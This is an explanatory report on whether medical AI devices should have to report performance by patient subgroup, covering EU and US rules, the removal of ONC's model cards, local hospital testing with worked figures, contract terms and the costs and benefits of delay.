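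The European Union's 2024 AI Act comes closer to a general duty to report results by group. An AI medical device usually counts as high-risk under the Act if the EU's medical device regulation requires an outside body to assess it. The instructions for a high-risk system must state its accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance for the specific people or groups on whom it is meant to be used. The company must also describe the system's accuracy for such groups in the technical documentation, a requirement that does not include the words "when appropriate".

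These duties cover women or older patients more clearly than they cover a make of scanner, because the Act refers to people. Patients with small pneumothoraces might count as a group, but a company could dispute that. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no numerical minimum for each group. The technical documentation goes to the assessing body and the authorities, not to the public, so hospitals would have to rely on the instructions that come with the product.

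The Act applies in addition to the medical device regulation, so a company must still provide clinical evidence that its device is safe and performs as intended. It can combine the documents for both laws in one file. As adopted, the Act would have applied these duties to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest.

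In 2021, Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) joined the FDA and Health Canada in publishing ten non-binding guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. One is that users should receive information on performance for appropriate subgroups. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that at a conference in Boston in October 2026, American and British officials discussed their work on rules better suited to generative AI.

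STANDING Together, an international project led from Britain, has published more detailed recommendations on health data. It asks the people who compile a dataset to document which groups are in it and which are missing. It asks developers to identify the groups at risk of harm from their product and test its performance in them. These recommendations are voluntary too, but a regulator or hospital could make them conditions of approval or purchase.

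### Generative AI

Generative AI, which produces text or images in response to a request, is much harder to test by subgroup. A chest X-ray tool receives one kind of image and gives one of a few answers, while a program that discusses symptoms may receive almost any question, in any wording, from a patient or a doctor. MedTech Dive reported in 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, but manufacturers are waiting to see how the FDA will evaluate such products.

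In August 2026 the FDA released a discussion paper on regulating medical devices that use generative AI. The paper is not guidance and does not set out what evidence companies will need, according to the page that introduces it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (FDA, 2026). The agency also leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to adopt the ideas. The paper contains 26 questions, and *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists evaluation before sale, monitoring afterwards and systems that act on their own among the topics.

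According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA's paper first proposes judging risk on two scales. One measures how independently the software acts, from giving general information to acting without supervision. The other measures how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. A program that explains a diagnosis before a clinic visit would usually rank as lower risk than one that tells a patient to change a dose immediately.

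The FDA is considering what it calls a competency-based approach to testing before sale. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the agency took inspiration from how human clinicians qualify. A company would run its software through benchmarks and then confirm the results in clinical use. DHInsights quotes the paper as saying that "it may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input", just as no medical school can test a student on every situation. The outlet suggests that regulation could combine exam-style tests with supervised pilots, periodic retesting and a defined scope of practice.

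An exam mark is also an average, so a program that answers 95 of 100 questions correctly might get all five questions about pregnancy wrong. Separate marks for each topic and type of patient would reveal this, but only if the exam had more than a few questions on each. A program could also give good advice to a doctor who uses clinical terms but bad advice to a patient who describes the same symptoms in everyday language.

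FDA staff have recognised part of this problem. Aldo Badano, who directs the agency's division for imaging and diagnostic software, told an advisory committee meeting in November 2024 that the challenges of generative AI devices include whether the datasets available for testing are adequate and diverse enough, according to RAPS.

The discussion paper attracted far more interest than the 2025 draft. RAPS's *GenAI* counted more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice. Businesses and healthcare providers emphasized different things.

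The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two risk scales in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but asks for objective criteria and worked examples. It objects to the idea of general "competency" and prefers tests of the specific tasks a device will perform, to identify where the system works reliably, where it does not and what remains uncertain. If these tests were applied to types of patient as well as tasks, they would amount to subgroup testing. The Chamber also wants the FDA to develop the standards with industry and standards bodies.

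The Chamber warns that sharp lines between risk categories would encourage manufacturers to design products around the boundaries. Requiring a minimum result for every subgroup could create a similar incentive. A company that could choose the groups might combine small pneumothoraces with medium ones so that the merged group passed. A regulator could prevent this by fixing the groups in advance.

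The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, has taken a broader position on generative AI, calling for oversight that depends on risk, protects patients and supports responsible innovation.

In *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, Vaidya (2026) reports that healthcare provider groups want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. If the FDA agreed, the company, rather than a small hospital, would have to check whether a program gives poor advice to pregnant patients. The company could still miss failures that depend on how a particular hospital uses the program.

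## What hospitals can learn before and after they buy

Suppose a hospital's purchasing committee is considering two requests. The radiologists want a chest X-ray triage tool like Qure.ai's, and the emergency doctors want to switch on a sepsis alert that came with the hospital's electronic health-record software. Either product could work well on average but badly for some patients. Different federal rules apply to them, so the committee will find different evidence on each.

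The FDA reviews the triage tool, so the committee can read its labelling and probably a public summary. It may find neither for the sepsis alert. Many decision-support tools in record software fall outside the FDA's device review, according to the blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026).

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), runs a separate scheme that certifies health record software against a list of criteria. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programs. According to an ONC report cited by the California Department of Justice (2026), nearly all non-federal acute care hospitals use certified software. ONC can therefore influence most of the market by changing its criteria.

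### The 31 source attributes

In December 2023 ONC finalised a rule, HTI-1, which added requirements for predictive tools. According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023), the rule defined a predictive tool as any technology that supports decisions with a model that has learned from training data, regardless of the tool's risk or intended use. The definition could therefore include a score that predicts missed appointments as well as a sepsis alert.

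From 1 January 2025, developers of certified software had to give users 31 pieces of information, called source attributes, about each predictive tool they supplied with it. ONC called the full set a model card. The table gives examples from the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) by HIMSS, a health technology association, and from the descriptions by Nonalgorithmic and the California Department of Justice.

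| Subject | Examples of what developers had to disclose |
|---|---|
| Origin | Who built the tool, who paid for it, when they released or revised it |
| Purpose | What the tool produces, its intended use and patients, uses outside its scope |
| Data | The training and test data, and any use of demographic, social or health-status data |
| Validity | How the developer validated the tool, including on outside data, and how well it performs |
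| Risks and upkeep | Known risks and limits, and plans for maintenance and monitoring |

The attributes most relevant to fairness were the tool's use of demographic data and the make-up of the training data. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) also lists "demographic validation benchmarks" among them. According to *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria* by AHIMA, an association of health information managers, hospitals would use the attributes to judge whether a tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe.

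A committee could learn a lot from such a card, but the make-up of the training data does not show how well a model performs in each group. The fairness attributes also concerned demographic subgroups. In the University of Michigan's tests, Epic's sepsis score performed worst for patients who did not yet have a blood culture order. A developer could have described its training patients by age, sex and race without revealing this.

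HTI-1 also left out many products. C&M Health Law's *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024) explains that the developer of the record software did not have to provide attributes for another company's tool, even if the tool's results appeared inside that software. Two sepsis alerts could therefore look the same to a nurse even though the rule covered only one of them.

### Why ONC dropped the model cards

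ONC proposed removing the model card requirement in December 2025 and did so in a rule known as HTI-5, released on 26 October 2026. The rule also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. It takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for three instructions that start on 1 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. Nonalgorithmic gives 28 December as the end date for the model cards. Hospitals that want a record of what their suppliers disclosed could save copies of the cards before then.

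ONC gave four reasons in its proposal, as the California Department of Justice summarises them:

- Most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the cards.
- The savings and benefits that ONC had expected from transparency had not appeared.
- Other technology companies with similar products did not face the same requirement.
- Removing the cards would encourage innovation by reducing the burden on developers.

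ONC wrote that it had found no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute, and no published research showing that the cards helped hospitals evaluate AI or use it well.

This is weak evidence that the cards were useless. ONC published its proposal three days before the requirement was a year old, which left little time for anyone to study the cards' use. A software company could count how often users open a model card, but it has no obvious reason to publish the figure. The count could also be low even if the cards were useful, because a purchasing committee might read a card once before hundreds of clinicians use the tool. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and that some commenters identified governance, purchasing and safety teams as the cards' actual readers.

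In the final rule, ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but kept to its plan. According to Nonalgorithmic, the agency argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the FDA and the federal anti-discrimination rule already address algorithm safety. The last argument is less convincing for the hospital's sepsis alert if the FDA does not review it.

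HHS estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion. Pennic explains that this is the present value of saving $108.1 million a year indefinitely from 2027, discounted at 7%. The total covers the whole rule, which removes 14 of the certification program's 60 criteria and revises seven others, including the one that contained the model cards. Many of the changes have nothing to do with AI, so the cards account for only part of the total. The savings are in developers' compliance costs, while a hospital that now has to collect the cards' information itself will spend staff time on it.

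ONC had also proposed removing all 13 privacy and security criteria, but it kept these after most commenters objected. Gayed (2026), in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, an investor newsletter that welcomes the rule, reports that small and rural providers were the most worried because they have the least power to get such features into a contract. They also have the least power to get information about a predictive tool, and they cannot easily check the algorithm themselves. That weakens the distinction Gayed draws between the two, which is that buyers cannot easily check security for themselves, whereas companies can compete on how well they explain their AI.

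The EHR Association (2026), which represents companies that make health record software, said it was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations and expected the changes to benefit developers and healthcare providers. Its statement did not mention model cards. In the rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC predicts that developers will have more time to support providers' specific needs. A hospital could take that as a reason to ask its supplier for subgroup results.

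### California's objections

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asked ONC in February 2026 to keep the cards. His strongest evidence came from a state Department of Justice inquiry, opened in August 2022, into how hospitals deal with racial and ethnic bias in commercial decision tools. Many hospitals told the department that they relied on the supplier's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. Hospitals generally knew little about how suppliers had built their models, because suppliers treated the details as proprietary. Some hospitals had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether that affected bias.

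The inquiry is useful evidence about what hospitals lack, though the letter omits how many hospitals took part and how many gave each answer. The inquiry also began more than two years before the model cards became compulsory, so it cannot show whether the cards helped. Bonta reports that providers say clear information from suppliers is important, which is evidence that they want it but not that they use it.

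The letter cites a March 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and others. The survey drew over 150 responses from members, and about 90% of respondents rated AI transparency as important. Support was particularly high for disclosing a model's limitations and testing it for bias in real use. The respondents had already joined an organisation that promotes responsible AI, so they probably care more about transparency than the average hospital does. They could also rate transparency as important without ever reading a model card. The coalition's trial of its own model cards in 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente, is better evidence. Those systems presumably saw some value in the cards, although they may be larger and better staffed than most.

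Bonta argued that if providers find model cards hard to use, ONC should improve the cards instead of abolishing them. Bonta also objected, fairly, that ONC had considered the burden on developers but not on hospitals. If 500 hospitals use the same sepsis alert, its developer can write one card for all of them. Without a card, each hospital may have to ask for the information separately, and some will not get an answer.

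### Why removing race is not enough

Some of the hospitals in California's inquiry had apparently assumed that a tool needed less checking if it didn't use race as an input. Bonta's letter describes two tools that show why this is unsafe. One, which researchers examined in *Science* in 2019, selected patients for extra care using their past healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients tended to cost less because they had less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were.

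The second tool, at the University of California San Francisco, predicted which patients would miss appointments so that staff could book another patient for the same time. Staff double-booked poorer and marginalised patients more often than other patients. The predictions might have been accurate, since patients without a car or paid leave may miss more appointments. But the patients who came faced a crowded clinic. A committee that tested only the tool's accuracy in each group could have missed this harm, because it came from how staff used the score.

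Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits healthcare providers from discriminating by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. A federal rule under that section applies this to decision-support tools. Among other things, it requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools used in patient care whose inputs measure any of these traits. HTI-5 does not remove this duty.

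The model card helped hospitals comply because developers had to disclose a tool's use of demographic data. After 28 December, the committee will have to ask the supplier whether the sepsis alert uses age or sex, and record the answer.

A list of inputs is a limited safeguard, however, because a hospital has to look at results to learn whether a tool disadvantages a group. An X-ray program that receives only an image may still miss more disease in one group. A sepsis alert may use age for a good medical reason and work equally well for old and young patients. The identification duty also does not cover subgroups such as patients with small pneumothoraces or those X-rayed on an old machine.

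State law may add to these duties. In a legal advisory from early 2025, Bonta listed practices that could violate California law, including double-booking patients because software predicts they are the type of person who misses appointments, and using past insurance claims to decide who gets access to care, if that disadvantages people who have lacked access before. California hospitals therefore have legal reasons to check how staff use a tool as well as how it performs.

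### Testing the triage tool locally

The committee can learn more by testing the triage tool on the hospital's own patients. Suppose the hospital takes 20,000 adult chest X-rays a year, of which 400 show a pneumothorax. In 240 of these, staff already knew about the condition and were checking on its treatment. The other 160 show new cases, one per patient. These figures are invented.

**Choosing the subgroups.** The committee should start with the patients the tool is meant to help, which means separating new pneumothoraces from known ones. Otherwise, the tool could score well by recognising chest drains in patients already treated. The hospital's radiologists might then separate images from portable and fixed machines, and small and large pneumothoraces. They could add sex and age because of the hospital's legal duties. They should write down the list before anyone runs the software.

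To assemble the test cases, someone searches a year of archived reports for mentions of a pneumothorax, and a radiologist confirms each case and records the size of the pneumothorax. The test also needs X-rays without a pneumothorax, which the hospital can choose at random. If a radiologist spends two minutes on each of 400 positive and 600 negative scans, the reading takes about 33 hours.

A search of reports cannot find pneumothoraces that the original radiologists missed. To look for them, the hospital could recheck every scan that the software flags but the report describes as clear, which would be about 780 scans at a specificity of 96%. This would add cases that the software caught and the radiologist missed, but none that both missed, so it would overstate the software's sensitivity. Rechecking a random sample avoids this bias but finds very few cases. If one clear report in 200 is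 wrong, the random sample of 600 scans would contain about three missed pneumothoraces.

**Comparing the results.** The software then runs on the stored images, and the committee counts how many of the new cases it flags.

| Machine | New pneumothoraces | Flagged | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 100 | 94 (94%) | 88% to 97% |
| Portable | 60 | 51 (85%) | 74% to 92% |
| Both | 160 | 145 (91%) | 85% to 94% |

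A gap this wide would occur by chance roughly 6% of the time if the tool worked equally well on both types of machine. That is a good reason to look at the nine missed cases and add another year of scans from the portable machines, but it is not strong enough evidence to accuse the company of selling a faulty product.

**Setting the threshold.** Some products have a fixed threshold. A hospital that can change its tool's threshold should first ask whether the FDA's authorisation allows this. Suppose a lower threshold would catch 55 of the 60 cases on portable machines instead of 51, but would reduce specificity from 96% to 93%. If the hospital used the lower threshold for all 19,600 X-rays without a pneumothorax, the tool would raise 588 more false alarms a year, or about 11 a week. If portable machines produced a quarter of those X-rays and the hospital changed the threshold only for them,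 there would be 147 more false alarms a year, or about three a week. Radiologists would then see four patients sooner each year, with about 37 additional false alarms for each of those patients.

The committee should confirm the new threshold on different cases, because it may suit these 60 patients partly by chance. It should also be more careful about setting thresholds by race or sex, because that would make a protected characteristic part of the decision. The hospital would need legal advice and a strong medical reason.

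**Running the software silently.** The tool then runs on live scans for, say, three months without showing its flags to anyone. This can reveal problems that stored images do not, such as a portable machine whose scans never reach the software. The hospital should count rejected and missing images for each type of machine, since the tool cannot help patients whose images it does not analyze.

In three months of silent running, a hospital would collect about 4,900 X-rays without a pneumothorax, enough to measure specificity to within about half a percentage point. It would add only about 40 X-rays with one, 15 of them from portable machines. Silent running can therefore show whether staff will face too many false alarms, but it adds little to what the hospital can learn about missed cases from its archive.

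A silent run is more valuable for the sepsis alert because a test on old records may accidentally include information that staff entered later, such as a diagnosis or a test result recorded under an earlier date. On live records, the software can use only what staff have entered so far. The committee should then count separately the alerts that came before staff suspected an infection.

**Monitoring after launch.** Radiologists still read every scan in a triage system, so the hospital can compare the tool's flags with their reports each month and keep cumulative counts for each subgroup. It can also track the share of each machine's scans that the tool flags, even without knowing the diagnoses. If that share doubles after an engineer adjusts a machine, someone should investigate without waiting for enough missed cases to show a fall in sensitivity.

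Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to record when staff override an alert or reverse a software decision, and how long each review takes. The post's example is Medicare's trial of AI in prior authorization, where a provider needs approval before giving certain treatments. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests and clinical review raised that to 84%, so reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. If the AI's job was only to approve clear cases and pass the rest to a person, many of those reversals may not reflect mistakes by the AI. A hospital with similar records could check whether staff reverse the software more often for some patient groups than for others.

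### What a small hospital cannot measure

A rural hospital with the same mix of patients that takes 3,000 chest X-rays a year would see about 60 that showed a pneumothorax, including 24 new cases. If the tool flagged 22 of the 24, its sensitivity would be 92%, with an interval from 74% to 98%, so the hospital could not tell whether the tool misses one new case in 50 or one in four.

Subgroups make this much harder. Only about nine of the new cases would come from portable machines. The rural hospital would need almost six years to collect the 139 new cases that give a five-point margin, and more than 15 years to collect that many from portable machines. The company would probably have replaced the software by then.

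The hospital can measure false alarms much sooner. Using 500 X-rays from one machine that show no pneumothorax, it could estimate a specificity of 96% to within about 1.7 percentage points. It can also count rejected images and make sure flags reach the worklist. To measure missed cases, it could pool results with similar hospitals. Otherwise, it depends on the company's subgroup results, which it can reweight to match the hospital's case mix.

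Olsen (2026), in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*, reports that the healthcare sector has asked HHS for help with governing AI and evaluating AI tools. A shared testing service could collect enough images of small pneumothoraces, or enough portable X-rays, to measure a tool's performance on them, which no small hospital could do alone.

### Putting subgroup results in the contract

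A hospital can use its purchase contract to require the information that ONC's rules no longer require. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into the agreement and asking for them again with every update to the model. Hospitals can base their form on Model Facts, a label that the Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI) first created for its own Sepsis Watch model and later revised to match HTI-1. According to DIHI's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*, the licence for the original label lets anyone adapt it, even for commercial use, if they credit the institute.

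*Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, from an online guide to clinical AI, describes an intake checklist that requires the attributes for clinical AI tools. The appendix, which predates HTI-5, warns that a supplier who refuses to provide them is breaking federal certification requirements. Hospitals will no longer be able to make that argument from 28 December, but they can still use the checklist and decline to buy if a supplier refuses.

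The attributes alone would not give the committee the results it needs for its triage tool. For that, the contract could require the company to:

- give the number of diseased patients and the number flagged in each agreed subgroup, at the operating point the hospital will use;
- include subclasses and equipment, such as small pneumothoraces and portable machines, as well as age, sex and race;
- report the number of images the software rejected in each subgroup;
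- repeat these results for every new version before the hospital installs it;
- let the hospital run the software silently and see the underlying scores before it commits to buy;
- allow the hospital to share its own test results with other hospitals;
- tell the hospital promptly about any subgroup in which the company finds worse performance;
- accept cancellation without a penalty if performance falls below an agreed level.

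The counts are more useful to a hospital committee than a general promise that the tool is "unbiased", the kind of assurance many Californian hospitals relied on. The committee can calculate a confidence interval from "51 of 60" and compare the company's figures with the hospital's own. It also needs some way to check the company's figures. Bonta's letter mentions a 2024 settlement between the Texas attorney general and a healthcare AI developer that Bonta says made false claims about its products.

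The right to cancel needs careful wording. If the contract sets a minimum sensitivity of 85% for portable machines, a tool that meets it could still score 80% by chance in a test of only 20 cases. The contract could allow cancellation only if the whole confidence interval is below the minimum, but with so few cases even a poor tool would rarely fail. A more workable term might let either side request a larger test, at the company's expense, when the hospital's result is below the minimum but part of the interval is not.

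A large hospital group can probably get many of these terms because the company wants its business. The rural hospital has less bargaining power, and if the supplier of its record software refuses, its only alternative may be to switch off the sepsis alert. It could negotiate jointly with other small hospitals, or ask for the results the company has already given to a larger customer. The company could easily send those unless the larger customer's contract keeps them confidential.

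## What a reporting requirement would cost and gain

A national rule would spare the rural hospital that negotiation, because every manufacturer would have to give every buyer the same results. It would also cost money and could delay useful products. The cost and the length of any delay would depend on what the rule required.

### Four designs

| Design | Who pays | What a buyer learns | How a company could evade it |
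|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reporting | Companies that choose to report | Whatever companies are willing to publish | Publish nothing |
| Compulsory reporting of existing data | Every company, for analysis and publication | Results for each recorded subgroup, often with wide intervals | Record less about the patients |
| Compulsory reporting with minimum numbers | Every company, for extra cases and labels; patients, if the launch is late | A fairly precise result for each named subgroup | Narrow the indications for use, or pick easy cases |
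| A minimum result in each named subgroup | As above, plus any retraining; patients, if a useful device never arrives | That the device passed, and by how much if the company must publish the figures | Merge a weak subgroup with a stronger one |

Companies would recover some of their costs from hospitals through higher prices.

Reporting is mostly voluntary now, so hospitals often cannot tell whether a company has tested a subgroup at all.

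Making companies report the data they already hold would answer that question cheaply. But a company that never records the size of a pneumothorax has no results by size to report, so the rule would give companies a reason to record less. A regulator could counter this by setting the list of subgroups and requiring companies to write "not tested" beside any they skipped. A hospital comparing two triage tools could then see whether either had not been tested on small pneumothoraces.

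Requiring a minimum number of cases in each subgroup would fill those gaps, but it would give companies a reason to narrow a tool's indications for use. A company that sought clearance for a chest X-ray tool only in patients who can stand would not need to report results for anyone else. A company could also meet the minimum for small pneumothoraces by choosing the most obvious ones.

The FDA's draft guidance on pulse oximeters would block some of these tactics. It combines minimum numbers of volunteers with limits on the gap in accuracy between skin tones. The FDA recommends that companies enroll healthy volunteers consecutively from the available pool and leave out anyone who helped to calibrate the device. It also recommends keeping every volunteer in the analysis, even those with missing readings, so a company could not quietly drop the people on whom its oximeter worked badly.

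Manufacturers objected strongly to the number of volunteers required. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders*, reports that two trade groups, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, called the minimum of 150 arbitrary. The international standard specifies 24. Both groups said that testing laboratories might not have room for such large studies and warned of shortages, especially of oximeters for newborns. AdvaMed added that makers of home oximeters might avoid FDA review by selling them as "wellness" products.

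The warning about wellness products is the most convincing of these, because a rule that drives companies out of review leaves buyers with less information than before. The complaint about the number of volunteers is weaker, because 24 volunteers split equally among three skin-tone groups would mean only eight people in each. MDMA said that the FDA had based its figure on data from a borderline device, but a test's accuracy matters most for borderline devices. The FDA also expects that some oximeters already on sale could meet the new criteria without major changes.

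### What the work would cost

For scale, the FDA charges $28,653 to review a 510(k), $191,020 for a De Novo request and $636,732 for premarket approval in the fiscal year that began in October 2026, according to its *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*. Small businesses pay a quarter of these amounts. They made up 51% of 510(k) submitters and 81% of De Novo submitters across all device types, according to the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*. Radiologists don't offer small businesses a similar discount, so a testing rule would burden small companies more than large ones.

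Simple labels are fairly cheap. *A comprehensive survey on deep active learning in medical image analysis* (2023) gives a median rate of $219 an hour for an American radiologist. If Qure.ai asked three radiologists to sort its 201 test pneumothoraces by size, and each spent two minutes on a scan, the work would take about 20 hours and cost about $4,400. If the company wanted 139 small pneumothoraces and a fifth of all cases were small, the radiologists would have to sort 695 cases, which would cost about $15,200.

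Outlining a tumour takes much longer. The same survey gives a figure of about an hour per patient for brain tumours on MRI, or $30,400 for 139 patients. In *YNetr* (2024), which describes a program that outlines liver tumours, each CT scan took 21 to 42 minutes to outline, including a senior doctor's check. But subgroup reporting seldom requires new outlines, because a category such as "small" or "portable machine" is usually enough.

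Subgroup reporting also requires labels only for the test set. In *Learned representation-guided diffusion models for large-image generation* (2023), a pathologist needed 5 to 10 seconds to describe a small patch of a tissue image, but describing all 15 million patches in the paper's breast cancer collection would take about 40,000 hours. A company that had to report results for a few hundred test cases would need far less labeling.

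Language models can reduce the work further. For the *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), a language model extracted labels from radiology reports. Three radiologists from a team of 17 then reviewed each X-ray and marked whether they agreed with all, most or few of the labels. Checking labels is quicker than creating them, but readers may accept suggested labels too readily. The method also can't supply the size of a pneumothorax if the report left it out.

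Some costs have no good public figures. The archived scans that companies obtain from hospitals seem to have no published price, and they could cost more than the labels when cases are rare. The trade groups' objections to the oximeter draft, as Al-Faruque reports them, include no dollar estimate for the extra volunteers.

Buyers' costs are also unclear. A radiologist quoted in *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice* said that a Swedish hospital had reviewed between 100 and 1,000 cases before installing its software. If each case took two minutes, the review would have taken between 3 and 33 hours, and good subgroup results from the company could save some of that time. RSNA's *Radiologists Urge Economic Realism in AI Adoption* describes the evidence on whether radiology AI pays for itself as sparse and incomplete.

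Review times are better documented. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* covers 952 AI devices authorised by June 2024 and gives median times of 134 days for a 510(k), 264 for a De Novo request and 349 for premarket approval, though the last figure is based on only four devices. For devices authorised in 2024, Almarie and colleagues found medians of 151 days for a 510(k) and 372 for a De Novo request. Neither study separates the time reviewers spend on subgroup results, so these figures don't show how many days a requirement would add.

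### The case for a short list

Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon argue in *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification* that testing subclasses need not burden companies much. Testing every subclass would be infeasible, since even a well-known skin disease dataset with more than 2,000 diagnostic categories left out some important visual differences.

Under one proposal, professional bodies such as the American College of Radiology would list the subclasses for each task and mark a few as "subsets of concern". A subclass would qualify only if a mistake on it would be dangerous and the software was likely to do badly because cases were rare, poorly labelled or easy to confuse with something else. For a pneumothorax detector, the subsets of concern would include patients without a chest drain.

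A company that already had enough of these cases would pay only to label them. Otherwise, it could look for the missing cases instead of collecting ten thousand more at random. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon expect retraining to be the only major cost, and only for companies whose software proves unsafe. They consider this a reasonable cost of doing business. Because the list would be public, a company could also see in advance what a product would have to pass and choose an easier task.

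The labelling figures support the first part of this argument. It is less certain that finding rare cases would cost little compared with developing the product, because the two researchers give no figures for this. They also want software to match doctors both overall and in each subset, so a company would have to know how well doctors do on subtle fractures or small pneumothoraces, which may require a reader study. They concede that pneumothorax has more subsets of concern than most conditions, because any untreated pneumothorax can be dangerous.

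Any list of subclasses will have gaps, so Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon also want experts to keep reviewing the software's errors after launch and to add any new problem subclass they find.

### When a delay saves lives

Collecting more cases takes time, and patients may miss out on a good device while they wait. The wait can still be worthwhile. For example, a health system might have 5,000 patients a year with a certain cancer, and a new device might improve detection for most of them but make it much worse for 500, whom staff can identify before the scan.

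| Patients with cancer | Found without the device | Found with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,500 | 4,050 (90%) | 4,320 (96%) | +270 |
| 500 | 400 (80%) | 200 (40%) | −200 |
| All 5,000 | 4,450 (89%) | 4,520 (90.4%) | +70 |

Overall, the device would find 70 more cancers a year, a modest improvement. If the health system used it only for the 4,500 patients it helps, the gain would be 270 a year.

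Suppose discovering this takes a year of extra testing, and 70 fewer cancers are detected because of the delay. After that, restricted use finds 200 more cancers a year than unrestricted use would have, which makes up for the loss in about four months (70/200 of a year).

The answer depends on the numbers. The next table shows the additional cancers found in the three years after the device's planned launch, assuming the company replaces the device at the end of that period.

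| What is true of the device | Released to everyone now | Released a year late, only where it helps | Time to repay the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 210 | 540 | 4 months |
| Sensitivity in the 500 falls only to 70% | 660 | 540 | 4.4 years |
| It falls to 40%, but in only 100 of the 5,000 | 762 | 588 | 6.4 years |
| It rises to 86% in the 500, so everyone benefits | 900 | 600 | Never |

There is a simple rule behind these results. Let G be the yearly gain among patients the device helps and L the yearly loss among those it harms. If the device would be in use for N years without a delay, a delay of T years is worthwhile when:

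T/N < L/G

In the original example, L/G is 200/270, or 0.74, so over three years even a two-year delay would be worthwhile. If sensitivity in the 500 fell only to 70%, L/G would be 50/270, or 0.19, and a delay longer than about seven months would not be worthwhile.

A regulator must decide on the delay before knowing which row of the table applies. Suppose it can only be the first row, where the delay gains 330 detections, or the last, where it loses 300. Waiting a year is worthwhile only if the chance of the first is above 48%. If the company needs only three months to find out which row applies, the threshold falls to about 12%. This favours requiring a quick analysis of existing data for every device, and a year of data collection only for devices that give real cause for concern.

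The regulator might avoid most of this loss by releasing the device immediately for the 4,500 while testing it on the other 500. If the device turned out to harm the 500, the health system would still have gained 270 detections a year from the start. If it helped them, the health system would have missed only 30 detections during the year of testing. This approach works only if someone suspects the right group before the launch.

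These sums treat all cancers as equally serious and ignore false alarms. They also subtract some patients' losses from other patients' gains. When the health system uses the device on everyone, the net gain of 70 is what remains after subtracting the 200 patients a year whose cancers doctors would have found without the device but miss with it.

### Subclasses known only after diagnosis

Suppose instead that the 500 patients have a rare, aggressive type of the cancer, which doctors can recognise only after a biopsy. Doctors can't exclude these patients from the scan because they don't yet know who has cancer. The health system can either use the device on everyone and gain 70 detections, or not use it at all.

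The buyer can still use the subclass result to choose between products. In the earlier example of two hypothetical cancer devices, a buyer might accept slightly lower overall sensitivity from the device that finds far more of the aggressive cancers.

Small pneumothoraces pose the same problem, since a radiologist learns the size only by looking at the scan. Chest drains are different because staff know who has one, but restricting a triage tool to patients with drains would defeat its purpose.

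### Responses to a poor result

When a company reports a poor result for a subgroup, the right response from a regulator or hospital depends on why the device fails and whether staff can recognise patients in that subgroup.

A warning is the cheapest response to poor performance in a subgroup. It can work when the user has time to act on it, for example by having every scan from a portable machine read a second time. In its draft guidance on AI, the FDA suggests that labelling should mention when the training data included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease, so that users are careful if the software suggests that diagnosis. Such a warning does not help when the software misses the disease and suggests nothing. The agency also cautions that disclosure may not control a serious risk.

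Restricting use protects patients better if staff can identify the patients it excludes and the hospital enforces the restriction. The simplest way to enforce it is to stop the software from receiving those patients' scans. They then need care at least as good as they had before.

A separate threshold for a subgroup can correct a device that ranks patients within it well but scores them all too low. The change causes some extra false alarms and can be in place within weeks. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* recommends that hospitals adjust thresholds when local tests show a need, and recalibrate a product only where the supplier supports it and the law permits. A new threshold helps little if the software can't distinguish sick patients from healthy ones in that subgroup, and staff can't apply one to a subclass until they have identified it.

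In that case the company has to retrain the model, usually with more examples from the subgroup. Retraining can change results for every other group, so the company should repeat the whole test on patients it did not use for training. If the change needs a new 510(k), the company pays another fee and waits several months.

Refusal makes sense when the device does more harm than good overall and the other remedies fail. It may also be right when the device does more good than harm overall but the harm falls on patients with the most dangerous form of a disease. A hospital can refuse more easily than a regulator, because its decision leaves the device available to patients elsewhere.

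### Does restriction deny people a useful tool?

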